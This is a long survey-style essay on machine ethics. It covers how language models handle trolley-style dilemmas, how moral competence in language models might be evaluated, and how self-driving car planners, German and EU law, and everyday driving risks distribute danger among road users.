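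The model recommended intervening in 19 cases and not intervening in one, and gave no definite recommendation in the other 11. About 5 per cent of the neurons on the lists had a description related to ethics. In the trolley cases, the highest-ranked ethics neuron was typically third on the list, compared with ninth for other moral questions. Some other prominent neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as the device that moved the trolley.

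Dasdan and colleagues hypothesise that the wording of a prompt selects a family of neurons and that the model then builds its answer within the frame those neurons provide. They didn't switch any neurons off to see whether the answers changed, and they kept only one answer per prompt. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from the 5 per cent figure, because a network could represent moral considerations in neurons whose descriptions never mention ethics.

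### Moral performance and moral competence

When a model answers that the bystander may turn the trolley, it may be weighing five lives against one, or repeating the usual reply to Thomson's case, learned from many examples in its training data. Changing the facts can show which. If the trolley is heading for one person and five people are on the side track, a model that has only learned to answer "pull the lever" will still give that answer, and following it would kill the five.

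In February 2026, Haas, Bridgers and Manzini, with the philosopher Joshua May and other colleagues, published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper discusses how to tell such models apart. It distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. In the example, both models perform well in Thomson's case, but only the one that responds to the number of lives could be competent. The difference matters for safety because a model that gets the right answer for the right reason is more likely to get new cases right.

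This is a fairly modest definition of competence. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a stronger kind, which requires motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack it. A model could meet Haas and colleagues' definition without caring about anyone, so researchers can at least test for that weaker kind of competence.

Haas and colleagues identify three problems for such tests, including the facsimile problem, which is that a model may only imitate moral reasoning. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes this as copying the surface form of moral reasoning without stable commitments behind it. Language models have been trained on the standard dilemmas and much of the writing about them, so a good answer to the footbridge case is weak evidence. May told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site,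 that tests need questions that are new to the models and that make it hard to guess what the questioner wants to hear. One of the paper's examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother.

Another problem is that many considerations bear on a moral question and interact with each other. Lying to your spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if you are planning a surprise party, whereas the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer for the party but not for the day, so Haas and colleagues want each test question to have many replaceable details, some morally relevant and some not. They also want researchers to vary the format. In one study they cite, models gave different and sometimes opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or open-ended.

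The remaining problem is that moral norms differ between cultures and between areas of life, while companies sell the same model everywhere. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' verdicts on real dilemmas matched people's when people agreed with each other. When people were divided, the models didn't reflect the range of opinions and relied on a narrower set of values. Haas and colleagues suggest that developing tests for particular cultures may require an international effort. These tests would help with questions such as how much priority to give the young, on which the Moral Machine's Eastern and Southern clusters differed, but they wouldn't settle how a model should answer when people in the same city disagree.

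By Haas and colleagues' standard, the results with pictures count more against the models than the results with moral theories. An instruction to be a utilitarian is a reason for a model's answer to change, but presenting the same facts as a picture is no reason to ignore how many people will die. The study with pictures is therefore evidence against competence in the models it tested, while Takemoto's curve, which measures agreement with users, is little evidence either way.

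### Finding the facts that matter

A trolley problem contains almost nothing except morally relevant facts, because its writer has removed details such as the weather, the passengers' conversation and the colour of the trolley. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar call this moral packaging in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a survey of 69 papers that tested the ethics of language models between 2020 and 2025. They compare it to doing 99 per cent of the work for the model and then testing the model on the last 1 per cent.

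Artificial dilemmas appeared in 37 of the 69 papers. All but one paper tested the model's verdicts, and 52 compared its answers with some reference standard, such as the judgements of online workers. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues counted a single paper that made models pick out the morally relevant details from a raw stream of information. They don't think most moral questions have one correct answer that a test can use, because reasonable people disagree. They would rather check whether a model's verdicts stay within an acceptable range, rest on adequate reasons and are consistent across similar cases, and whether its mistakes are reasonable.

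In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the parts of moral reasoning that prepackaged cases hide. They gave six models and a group of ordinary people 12 short cases from earlier studies. For each case, respondents had to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information they would want. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses without knowing who or what had written them.

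With these ready-made cases, no model did significantly worse than the ordinary people on any of the five tasks. Kilov and colleagues then wrote 12 new cases that mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded words. This time, three of the models did worse at finding the relevant features. The table converts the results for this task into the probability that a judge would prefer the model's list to the ordinary person's.

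| Model | Ready-made cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Kilov and colleagues call this a "striking reversal", which seems too strong. Even Claude, the worst performer on the new cases, would win about two comparisons in five. The models also did as well as people at giving reasons and reaching conclusions. The human responses weren't typical, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case but used each model's first response.

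It also isn't clear that the irrelevant details caused the decline. The models may have seen the old cases in training but can't have seen the new ones, and most of the judges in the second experiment lived in Britain instead of North America. A cleaner test would add irrelevant details to only half of the new cases.

Professional philosophers also answered the new cases, and the judges didn't prefer their responses to those of ordinary people on any task. Philosophical training may not help with everyday dilemmas, or judges without that training may not recognise the benefit. If the judges can't recognise it, their preferences are a poor measure of the models' competence too.

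### Newer models and better scores

Later work by some of the same researchers is more favourable to the models. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids human judges by testing whether a model identifies the same moral features after a change that shouldn't matter. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar describes a test of this kind with 1,000 cases. His team added irrelevant details, distracting remarks or a surrounding chat, and the models still found much the same features. A very small model, with half a billion parameters, failed badly.

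This is good evidence that the newer models resist distraction in text. But a model that missed the same important fact every time would also give stable answers. Lazar also admits that the test may not be hard enough to tell good models apart.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. It re-examined *MoReBench* (2025), a set of 1,000 dilemmas for which philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. Leading models had covered only about 60 to 75 per cent of these points when they wrote an ordinary analysis. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison was unfair because the philosophers had received different instructions, so they asked models to write the same kind of list for 100 of the dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 covered 89.0 per cent of the philosophers' points, GPT-5.4 88.0 per cent and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.6 per cent.

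Giving people and models the same task is clearly fairer, but the list-writing task hardly separates strong models from weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a far smaller model than Gemini, covered 86.2 per cent of the points, more than Gemini did. When the models wrote ordinary analyses of the same cases, Llama covered only 53.5 per cent and Gemini 71.9 per cent. The list-writing task may mainly measure whether a model can produce a long list of things that often matter in ethics.

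Zhu and Lazar treat the lists as evidence of moral knowledge, but accept that organising the points into a good argument is a different skill. They also found that 44 per cent of the philosophers' criteria broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those criteria raised the models' scores by 18.4 percentage points on average, so some of the models' apparent weakness came from the marking.

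May and Lazar draw different conclusions from this research. May doesn't believe that current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might. Lazar considers reasoning about a single case in text "either solved or solvable". They differ partly because Lazar's claim is narrower. It doesn't cover whether a model's judgements about different cases are consistent, or how well models reason about cases shown in pictures. His group has labelled 190 video clips for the visual cases but has no human results to compare with.

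### The comparison with people

Lazar's group also tested whether models' judgements were coherent. They wrote 100 sets of seven statements, each describing a slightly better or worse outcome than the last. A model chose between each statement and 30 unrelated ones, 20 times each. If its values are coherent, it should choose a statement more often as the outcome gets better. The best models scored between 70 and 80 per cent, and a model that hadn't yet been trained to answer questions scored 10 per cent.

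One could reply that people would not score 100 per cent either. Bigman and Gray found that people's answers to such dilemmas depend on how the question is asked, and Jin and colleagues found that the answers can change after a short discussion. Even Thomson eventually changed her mind about the switch case.

People also justify their answers afterwards. Dasdan and colleagues cite the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's view that moral intuitions come quickly and rationalisation follows more slowly. Moral philosophers often work in this order too. Long before she had an explanation that satisfied her, Thomson was sure that the surgeon must not operate. If inconsistency and late justification showed a lack of moral competence, hardly anyone would be morally competent.

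Lazar answers that people's inconsistency has other checks, including institutions that hold them to account, social pressure and ordinary moral feelings. He adds that human limits shouldn't set the standard for AI. The point about institutions is stronger because it gives a reason to ask more of a model than of a person. Another difference is that a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand people who judge a case badly will probably make different ones.

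The reply does succeed against one common argument, that a poor explanation shows the judgement behind it was poor. Someone can reliably notice that a plan uses a man as a mere means and still be unable to say what is wrong with it. Moral competence depends on what produced the verdict, which a person's or a model's later explanation may not describe accurately. How clearly a model explains its verdict is therefore only weak evidence of whether it is competent. Of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed, 33 asked models to justify their verdicts, but none investigated whether the verdicts actually rested on those justifications.

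## Whether a car must reason ethically or can follow rules set in advance

A language model can write several paragraphs about a dilemma before answering, but a self-driving car has to pick a new path many times a second. However, as Lin pointed out, the car's designers can settle moral questions long before an emergency. How much of the car's reasoning they can do in advance depends partly on what counts as ethical reasoning.

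### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

In 2009 the philosopher James Moor, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, sorted machines as follows:

- **Ethical impact agents** have good or bad effects on people, whatever their designers had in mind. A watch that gets its owner to appointments on time is one.
- **Implicit ethical agents** behave well because their designers built safety or reliability in. A cash machine that checks the account and pays out the right amount is one.
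- **Explicit ethical agents** apply general principles to many kinds of situation and can work out a reasonable answer when the principles conflict.
- **Full ethical agents** can do this too, and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality, which is the capacity to have thoughts about things. Normal adult humans are the main example.

Every self-driving car is at least an ethical impact agent, since it can kill people, but driving doesn't seem to require a full ethical agent. Moor pointed out that a chess program plays well without consciousness or free will, because it gets the information it needs and processes it well. A car seems able to brake for a pedestrian in the same way.

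That leaves implicit and explicit agents. Moor thought that aiming only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". He thought the most serious objection to explicit agents was that computers lacked common sense, on which ethics depends heavily. But he expected explicit agents to do well enough in a limited set of situations, and mentioned robotic cars as machines that were already quite adaptable.

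The boundary between the two kinds is unclear. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) count a machine as explicit if its programming or reasoning directly contains moral premises. They also complain that Moor never defines a moral agent, which leaves room to dispute whether an aircraft's autopilot is an agent at all. Suppose a line in a car's code gives injuries to cyclists and passengers equal weight. The car is an explicit ethical agent by Tolmeijer and colleagues' test, but probably not by Moor's description, because it can't reinterpret that line when following it leads to a bad result.

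### A planner with moral principles in its cost function

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a planner of this in-between sort. It works in four steps:

1. The planner generates many possible paths from the car's current position and calculates a risk for every road user on each path.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
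3. It calculates a cost for each path in the best level that contains any.
4. The car starts along the path with the lowest cost, and a moment later the planner begins again.

Risk is the probability of a collision, *p*, multiplied by the harm, *H*. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely route, with a bell-shaped spread of other possibilities around it. The planner calculates *p* by comparing these predictions with where the car would be.

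*H* runs from 0, for no injury, to 1. It depends mainly on how suddenly the collision would change each party's velocity. For road user A in a collision with B, the change is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B\,v_{\text{rel}}}{m_A + m_B}, \qquad v_{\text{rel}}^2 = v_A^2 - 2v_A v_B\cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between their directions and *v*_rel is their speed relative to each other. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a stationary 75 kg pedestrian, her velocity changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The planner converts this change into harm with

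$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from American crash records, and *c*_area depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted one version for people in vehicles and another for unprotected road users such as pedestrians and cyclists. The result is roughly the probability of a serious injury.

This model already contains moral decisions. It leaves out property damage and personal features such as age and gender. Its designers also declined to rank death against a lifelong disability, so the model treats all injuries above a certain severity the same.

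The risk changes as the car moves along a path. The chances of hitting the same cyclist at successive moments aren't independent, so the planner doesn't add them up. It uses the highest value:

$$R(u) = \max_t\, p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

where *u* is the path and *t* is time. The planner then compares the risk with the maximum acceptable risk, *R*_max. If overtaking some cyclists would exceed the limit, the car has to stay behind them. The limit can't be zero, because a car that accepted no risk would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem. Geisslinger and colleagues don't propose a value. They point out that governments already make this kind of trade-off when they set speed limits.

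For valid paths, the total cost includes risk, comfort and how quickly the car reaches its destination. If no path is valid, only risk counts. The risk cost is

$$J_{\text{Risk}} = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M - w_B J_R$$

where each *w* is a weight. For *n* road users, the four parts are

$$J_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i R_i \qquad J_E = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}|R_i - R_j|$$

$$J_M = \left(\max_i H_i\right)^{\gamma} \qquad J_R = \sum_i r_i R_i$$

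*J*_B is the average risk, so reducing it reduces the total. *J*_E is the average difference in risk between two road users, so it penalises a path that puts nearly all the risk on one person. *J*_M depends only on the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely. It applies the maximin principle, which Geisslinger and colleagues take from the philosopher John Rawls. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks this term to compensate for leaving out probability.

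*J*_R reduces the weight of people who are responsible for the danger. The planner assigns each road user a responsibility *r* of at least 0 but less than 1. It works out the area each person could reach without breaking a traffic rule, and someone who would be hit outside that area bears some responsibility. Drivers of motor vehicles also get a small amount simply for the danger their vehicles bring, and so does a vehicle that would run into another from behind.

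Geisslinger and colleagues intended that the car would never gain by endangering a responsible person, but the formula for *J*_R does not ensure this. *J*_B divides the risks by the number of road users, *n*, but *J*_R does not. With three road users, anyone whose *r* is above one third adds less to *J*_B than *J*_R subtracts, so this part of the cost falls as that person's risk rises. Dividing *J*_R by *n* as well would fix this.

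### One choice between two paths

Suppose a cyclist swerves in front of a self-driving car to avoid an opening door, while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The self-driving car can brake in its lane or brake and steer towards the centre line. If it stays in its lane, it has a 2 per cent chance of hitting the cyclist, with a harm of 0.5. If it steers, it has a 1 per cent chance of hitting the oncoming car, with a harm of 0.6 to both the passenger and the other driver. These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out the smaller risks.

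With γ at 10, the costs in thousandths are:

| | Brake in lane | Brake and steer |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 10 | 0 |
| Passenger's risk | 0 | 6 |
| Oncoming driver's risk | 0 | 6 |
| Average risk (*J*_B) | 3.3 | 4.0 |
| Inequality (*J*_E) | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Worst harm (*J*_M) | 1.0 | 6.0 |

Steering has the higher average risk but spreads the risk more evenly. The choice therefore depends on the weights:

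| Weights for average, inequality and worst harm | Brake in lane | Brake and steer | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 3.3 | 4.0 | Lane |
| 1, 1, 0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | Steer |
| 1, 1, 1 | 11.0 | 14.0 | Lane |
| 1, 3, 1 | 24.3 | 22.0 | Steer |

Equal weights aren't neutral, because their effect depends on the exponent γ. With γ at 20 instead of 10, the worst-harm term almost disappears and equal weights make the car steer. With γ at 1, that term is about 100 times larger than the others and practically determines the result alone. Setting γ is therefore a moral choice about who faces the danger, though few people would recognise it as one.

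Responsibility can also change what the car does. Suppose the cyclist had just ridden through a red light and the planner gives her an *r* of 0.7. With the corrected formula and weights of 1, 1 and 0, the cost of staying in the lane falls from 10.0 to 7.7, so the car now stays in its lane.

A limit can rule out a path before the planner applies any weights. If *R*_max were 0.008 for each person, the cyclist's risk of 0.010 would rule out staying in the lane. If *R*_max were 0.005, both paths would exceed it, and the planner would again use the weights to choose between them.

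According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), Kirchmair and Paulo objected in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023) that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles can directly oppose each other. Opposition between principles isn't enough to reject the planner, because people need weights precisely when principles conflict. But the inequality term can produce a result that hardly anyone would defend.

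A third path might leave the cyclist's risk at 10 thousandths and raise the passenger's and the oncoming driver's to 5 each, in collisions less severe than the cyclist's. This path is worse for two people and better for nobody, but because the risks are more equal, its cost with weights of 1, 3 and 1 is 17.6, the lowest of the three. Philosophers call this problem the levelling-down objection to equality. A designer could avoid it by discarding any path that is worse than another for someone and better for nobody, but would have to notice the problem first.

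### Results in 2,000 scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, set in towns and on country roads and highways in the United States, Europe and China. Some scenarios reproduced recorded traffic and others were deliberately dangerous. The researchers weighted all the principles equally and compared the planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only its own car's risk and a standard one that ignored risk.

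Most risks were close to zero, so the comparison used the 100 highest for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced these risks compared with the standard one. The car's own risk was similar with both, but the ethical planner put other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, at clearly lower risk than the selfish one did. Their risk fell by more than the car's rose. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than people in vehicles, because a crash hurts them more.

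The crashes in the simulations mostly followed the same pattern, but total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was about equal with the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to errors in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The clearest evidence for the ethical planner is therefore that it lowered the risks its own model predicted, which is weaker than evidence that it prevented injuries.

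The other road users in these simulations followed fixed routes and didn't react to the car, so the researchers left out responsibility, and the test couldn't have exposed the problem with *J*_R. TUM (2023), the Munich university where all three worked, reported that the planner had run only in simulations and that researchers would next test it on the road with a research car called EDGAR.

### Risk from each road user's point of view

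Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the Munich planner assesses every risk from the car's own perspective. Suppose an automated car overtakes a slower car, passing through its driver's blind spot, and pulls in ahead. The automated car has tracked both vehicles throughout and calculates a low risk. But the other driver didn't see it coming and can't predict what it will do next, so the risk is higher from her position.

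Tolksdorf and colleagues write that the Munich planner doesn't account for differences in how uncertain road users are about what the other will do, or in how badly a collision would hurt each of them. They are right about uncertainty but seem to be wrong about harm, because the planner's formula gives the pedestrian in the earlier example a change in velocity 20 times the car's.

Their own planner can minimise any of three costs. Leaving out the adjustment for how far ahead a risk lies, these are

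$$J_{\text{ego}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o R^{\text{car}\leftarrow o} \qquad J_{\text{alt}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_o R^{o\leftarrow\text{car}} \qquad J_{\text{coll}} = \frac{J_{\text{ego}} + J_{\text{alt}}}{2}$$

where *N* is the number of other road users, the first *R* is the car's risk from road user *o*, and the second is the risk to *o* from the car, as *o* would assess it. The egoistic cost counts only the car's risk, the altruistic cost only other people's, and the collective cost both.

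They ran 683 scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 with merging traffic and 65 from a recorded American highway. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent and cut the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent. The altruistic version had the highest total risk, because it exposed the car to much more danger without consistently making others much safer.

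The versions also drove differently. At one T-junction, the egoistic car turned left before an approaching vehicle arrived, while the other two stopped to let the vehicle pass. When merging, the collective car accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers could predict its movements well, and otherwise waited for a larger gap.

The researchers assumed a low, moderate or high level of uncertainty in these predictions, because models of what other drivers expect from a car are still at an early stage. Their percentages measure calculated risk, not injuries. The collective cost is proportional to everyone's total risk, so it resembles *J*_B and has no term for equality or for the person who is worst off.

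A car that appears unexpectedly in front of a driver frightens her and may make her brake or swerve and cause a crash. The fright and the danger both matter morally, but a planner should probably treat them separately, since either can occur without the other. The blind-spot example still exposes a gap in the Munich planner. Designers could close it by adding another estimate to the calculation, without making the car reason about ethics, but the planner couldn't have discovered the gap itself.

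### What German and European rules require

German lawyers were discussing dilemmas like these long before Foot's tram. In 1915 the jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can't stop in time and must choose whether to kill the people ahead, to the left or to the right. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car from a passenger train onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, warns against simply copying these cases into rules for cars. Kohler and Welzel asked whether a court should punish someone who acted in an emergency, whereas a regulator must decide beforehand what every car should do.

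Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, set up in 2016, published 20 rules in 2017. As Chen and colleagues summarise them, accident software may not rely on people's personal attributes, and human life comes before property. Under Rule 8, genuine dilemmas depend too much on the situation to be standardised. Rule 9 forbids offsetting victims against each other but allows general programming that reduces the number of injuries. It also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who had no part in creating them.

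The ban on offsetting and the permission to reduce injuries seem to conflict. One way to reconcile them is to distinguish setting a general policy from choosing a victim. A rule that every car should brake as hard as possible will reduce injuries without singling anyone out, whereas a rule that a car should swerve into one bystander to save five people sacrifices the bystander. Planners like the Munich one fall in between, since they shift small risks between people whom nobody has singled out to die.

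von Ungern-Sternberg (2019), in *Tod durch Algorithmus?*, sets out the constitutional argument behind such caution. Human dignity forbids treating a person as a mere object or an exchangeable quantity, and all people have equal worth. Allowing algorithms to decide about life and death could therefore look like official approval for valuing some lives above others. This is a strong argument against scoring people by age or status. It is weaker against a planner that counts the same injury equally whoever suffers it, though such a planner still adds people's risks together.

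Parliament took up much of this when it amended the Road Traffic Act in July 2021. The bill before the Bundestag gave the lack of harmonised international rules as a reason for national ones. As Hölzer explains, section 1e of the Act now requires a self-driving car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

1. Its design aims to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If harm to one legal interest or another is unavoidable, it takes account of their importance and gives human life the highest priority.
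3. If harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it does not weigh people by personal characteristics.

Under these conditions, a car must hit an empty parked van rather than a child, and it may not choose between two pedestrians by age or sex. But they don't determine whether five lives outweigh one, or how to compare a small chance of killing someone with a large chance of breaking someone's leg. The Munich planner would meet the third condition on age and sex, but it is less clear whether having ridden through a red light counts as a personal characteristic. The Act doesn't provide the weights *w*, the exponent γ or the limit *R*_max, so someone has to choose them.

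Kirchmair criticises the Act for this reluctance. He argues that the law must decide, because neither companies nor private individuals may make decisions about life and death except in emergencies such as self-defence. His example is a Mercedes representative who announced that the company's self-driving cars would put their occupants' safety before that of people outside. In Kirchmair's view, the state's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights supports minimising harm, possibly even when that means offsetting lives. On that last point he goes further than the ethics commission.

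A stricter international rule, United Nations Regulation 157, already applies to cars with level 3 automated lane keeping. It allows a car to swerve only if swerving is at least as safe as braking for its occupants and other road users, causes no collision with anyone in the predicted path, and doesn't force another vehicle to brake unmanageably hard. Steering in the cyclist example would fail the first test because it raises both the passenger's risk and the total risk.

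Hölzer, who also works for Mercedes-Benz on the ethics of automated driving, argues that the Act and the regulation lead to much the same behaviour. A car can't determine that swerving reduces harm unless it can predict the result, and after leaving the road it may skid, roll over or hit something its sensors missed. He thinks braking should be the default until software can estimate these risks reliably. A car that follows this default needs very little moral reasoning. But choosing the default is itself a moral decision, since whoever chooses it accepts that the car will sometimes hit a person whom swerving would have saved.

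An expert group of the European Commission published 20 recommendations in 2020. As Geisslinger and colleagues report, the group treated dilemmas as a limiting case of managing risk and called for "shared ethical principles" to guide how risk is managed. It also wanted pedestrians and cyclists to be protected to a similar level as other road users, and it thought a single principle for distributing risk was not enough. The recommendations are not binding, so manufacturers can ignore them. The European Union's AI Act is binding but mostly concerns procedure. *According to Whose Morals?* reports that the Act calls for transparency and human oversight but leaves the moral rules open.

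The German rule on dilemmas was still in place when Hölzer wrote in December 2025, and the pressure for reform has been about other matters. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), an industry association's position paper, calls for operating permits that apply across the European Union and simpler procedures for adding neighbouring streets to an approved area. Its proposals would also allow companies, as well as individuals, to act as a car's legally required technical supervisor. None of these changes would specify how a planner should compare a cyclist's risk with a passenger's.

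### Who sets the numbers, and when rules fail

The best argument for fixed rules is that people can check them before anyone gets hurt. A regulator can run the same scenario twice and see whether the car does the same thing. If the public dislikes the result, someone can change a weight for every car of that model. GPT-4o reversed one of its preferences because of a single sentence in its instructions, and a regulator could hardly approve a car whose treatment of pedestrians was that easy to alter.

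Choosing the rules is harder. Geisslinger and colleagues hope that road users will agree on the weights, and plan surveys to find out what people want. They also say that letting users choose is important. Kirchmair's objection to private choice is persuasive, because a passenger who increases his own protection puts people outside the car in more danger, and they had no say. Bonnefon and colleagues' surveys suggest that many buyers would choose to protect themselves in this way.

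The public would have difficulty choosing weights directly, since almost nobody has an opinion about whether γ should be 10 or 20. It would make more sense to ask people, or their representatives, which path a car should take in a few hundred realistic situations with stated risks. Engineers could then look for weights that produce those answers and publish the cases where none fit. This would be one way to meet Paulo and Kirchmair's demand, quoted by Hölzer, that "regulation needs to talk to code". A majority could still choose rules that treat a minority badly, so the process would need limits like the German ban on using personal characteristics.

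A planner that ignores risk still distributes it, as the standard planner did in the Munich simulations. So does a neural network that learns to drive by imitating people, but how it weighs that risk depends on millions of numbers that nobody chose for moral reasons. The Ethical Decision Head, which learned partly from two people's preferences, had a similar drawback. People can at least see and debate the weights in an explicit cost function.

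The strongest objection to rules is that they fail in cases the people who wrote them didn't foresee. *According to Whose Morals?* warns that software may apply a coded moral principle too rigidly where a person would use judgement. Geisslinger and colleagues mention one such case, from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. A pedestrian who runs into the road may be careless or running for his life from someone. The Geisslinger planner would assign him the same responsibility for breaking a traffic rule in either case.

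A car with better moral reasoning might not do better in this case. Anyone who knew the man was fleeing would excuse him, but the car would have to work that out from a glimpse of him running. If it can't, the more sensible fix is to give responsibility a small weight, or none when the car is deciding whom to endanger. A designer can see this in advance, without knowing which pedestrians will have a good excuse.

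German law requires a car in a situation beyond its programming to recognise that it has reached its limits, bring itself to a state of minimal risk, usually by stopping, and notify its technical supervisor, who can clear a different manoeuvre. This leaves the moral judgement to a human when there is time for it, and when there isn't, the car can usually do little except brake. The approach fails when stopping is dangerous, for example on a railway crossing, and the supervisor can't respond quickly enough.

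For emergencies, a car seems to need explicit moral values in Tolmeijer and colleagues' sense, but not the ability to reason about them that Moor hoped for. People can do that reasoning beforehand and revise it after crashes. Moor separated whether a robot is competent to decide from whether people should let it. The second question would remain even if a car could reason well about whom to endanger, because the people at risk could reasonably want to know the rules before they stepped into the road.

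## Everyday driving as a test of moral judgement

*Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that everyday questions, such as whether an approaching car will slow down for a pedestrian, are harder than tragic dilemmas and matter more. Himmelreich, a philosopher working with engineers at Stanford, was surprised that they spent lab meetings on how a car should approach a crosswalk, because he had thought the question was easy.

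### Small risks in a large fleet

People find crosswalks easy because they drive by intuition. A driver who can't see past a parked van slows down a bit, but an engineer has to specify how much, and whether it depends on the time of day or on a car close behind. Training the software to imitate people doesn't solve this, because people drive badly and unfairly. Himmelreich cites research in Portland, Oregon, which found that twice as many cars passed Black pedestrians waiting to cross as passed white ones, and that Black pedestrians waited about a third longer.

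He also argues that "algorithms become policy", because one decision by engineers sets how every car in a fleet behaves. If a fleet makes *N* approaches to a crossing and a cautious approach lowers the chance of a collision by Δ*p* each time, caution prevents *N*Δ*p* collisions on average.

Suppose that slowing down for a half-hidden crossing takes two extra seconds and prevents one collision in every 10 million approaches. (These numbers are invented.) Someone who passes 20 such crossings a day for 50 years makes 365,000 approaches, so she has less than a 4 per cent chance of ever having a collision that slowing down would have prevented. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each pass 100 crossings a day makes 365 million approaches a year, so slowing down would prevent

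$$365{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000} \approx 36$$

collisions a year. It would also cost passengers about 200,000 hours a year in total.

The trade-off at each crossing is the same whatever the size of the fleet. Preventing one collision takes about 5,600 hours of extra travel, whether people or machines are driving. Human drivers already make this trade-off collectively, but with self-driving cars, a few engineers make it for everyone and can estimate the total in advance.

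The same calculation applies to trolley cases. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* uses an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. Even if a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would be about 1,000 a year. At that rate, the fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 200 miles a day, would meet one about every 16 years. Slowing down at crossings would prevent about 600 collisions in that time. Nobody has measured either rate, but trolley cases would matter more than slowing down at crossings only if they were hundreds of times more common or slowing down prevented far fewer collisions.

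Every choice of speed raises the same kind of question. Himmelreich points out that any car going faster than walking pace may be unable to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody wants all traffic to move that slowly. Small changes in how a fleet accelerates and brakes also affect energy use and pollution. Liability could distort these choices too, because American courts base damages partly on lost earnings. A company that wanted only to minimise its payouts would make its cars drive more carefully in rich neighbourhoods than in poor ones.

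Himmelreich concludes that extreme situations are "a distraction". This goes a little too far, because choosing a speed also requires deciding how bad each injury is, and Keeling could say that trolley cases help with that. But they don't help anyone decide how many hours of travel are worth one broken leg.

### Testing for common sense

Human learners take a short driving test, and the examiner assumes they have the common sense to cope with whatever the test left out. In 2021, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues argued in *From driverless dilemmas to more practical commonsense tests for automated vehicles* that testers shouldn't assume this about self-driving cars. They wanted to keep using difficult situations to reveal how a driver behaves, but to make the situations realistic and include them in tests on the rules of the road.

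They want a car's driving to be safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform (treating similar situations alike), comfortable and explainable. Predictability depends on what other people expect. A car that obeys every traffic law could still mislead a pedestrian if it slows down near a crossing for some unrelated reason, because she may think it has seen her and step out.

The researchers think of good driving as a ranking of preferences, for instance safety first, then the rules of the road, then the flow of traffic. A car also needs to know when it may break a rule and by how much. As with the ranked rules in MoralityGym, small gains are a problem. A car that gave safety absolute priority would never overtake anyone, because even a slight gain in safety would outweigh any delay.

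Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević (2023), in *Moral judgment in realistic traffic scenarios*, raise a different objection to trolley cases, that they leave out the driver's character. They propose instead the agent, deed and consequences model, in which people judge a driver's action by combining the driver's character and intentions, whether the action follows the rules, and what happens as a result.

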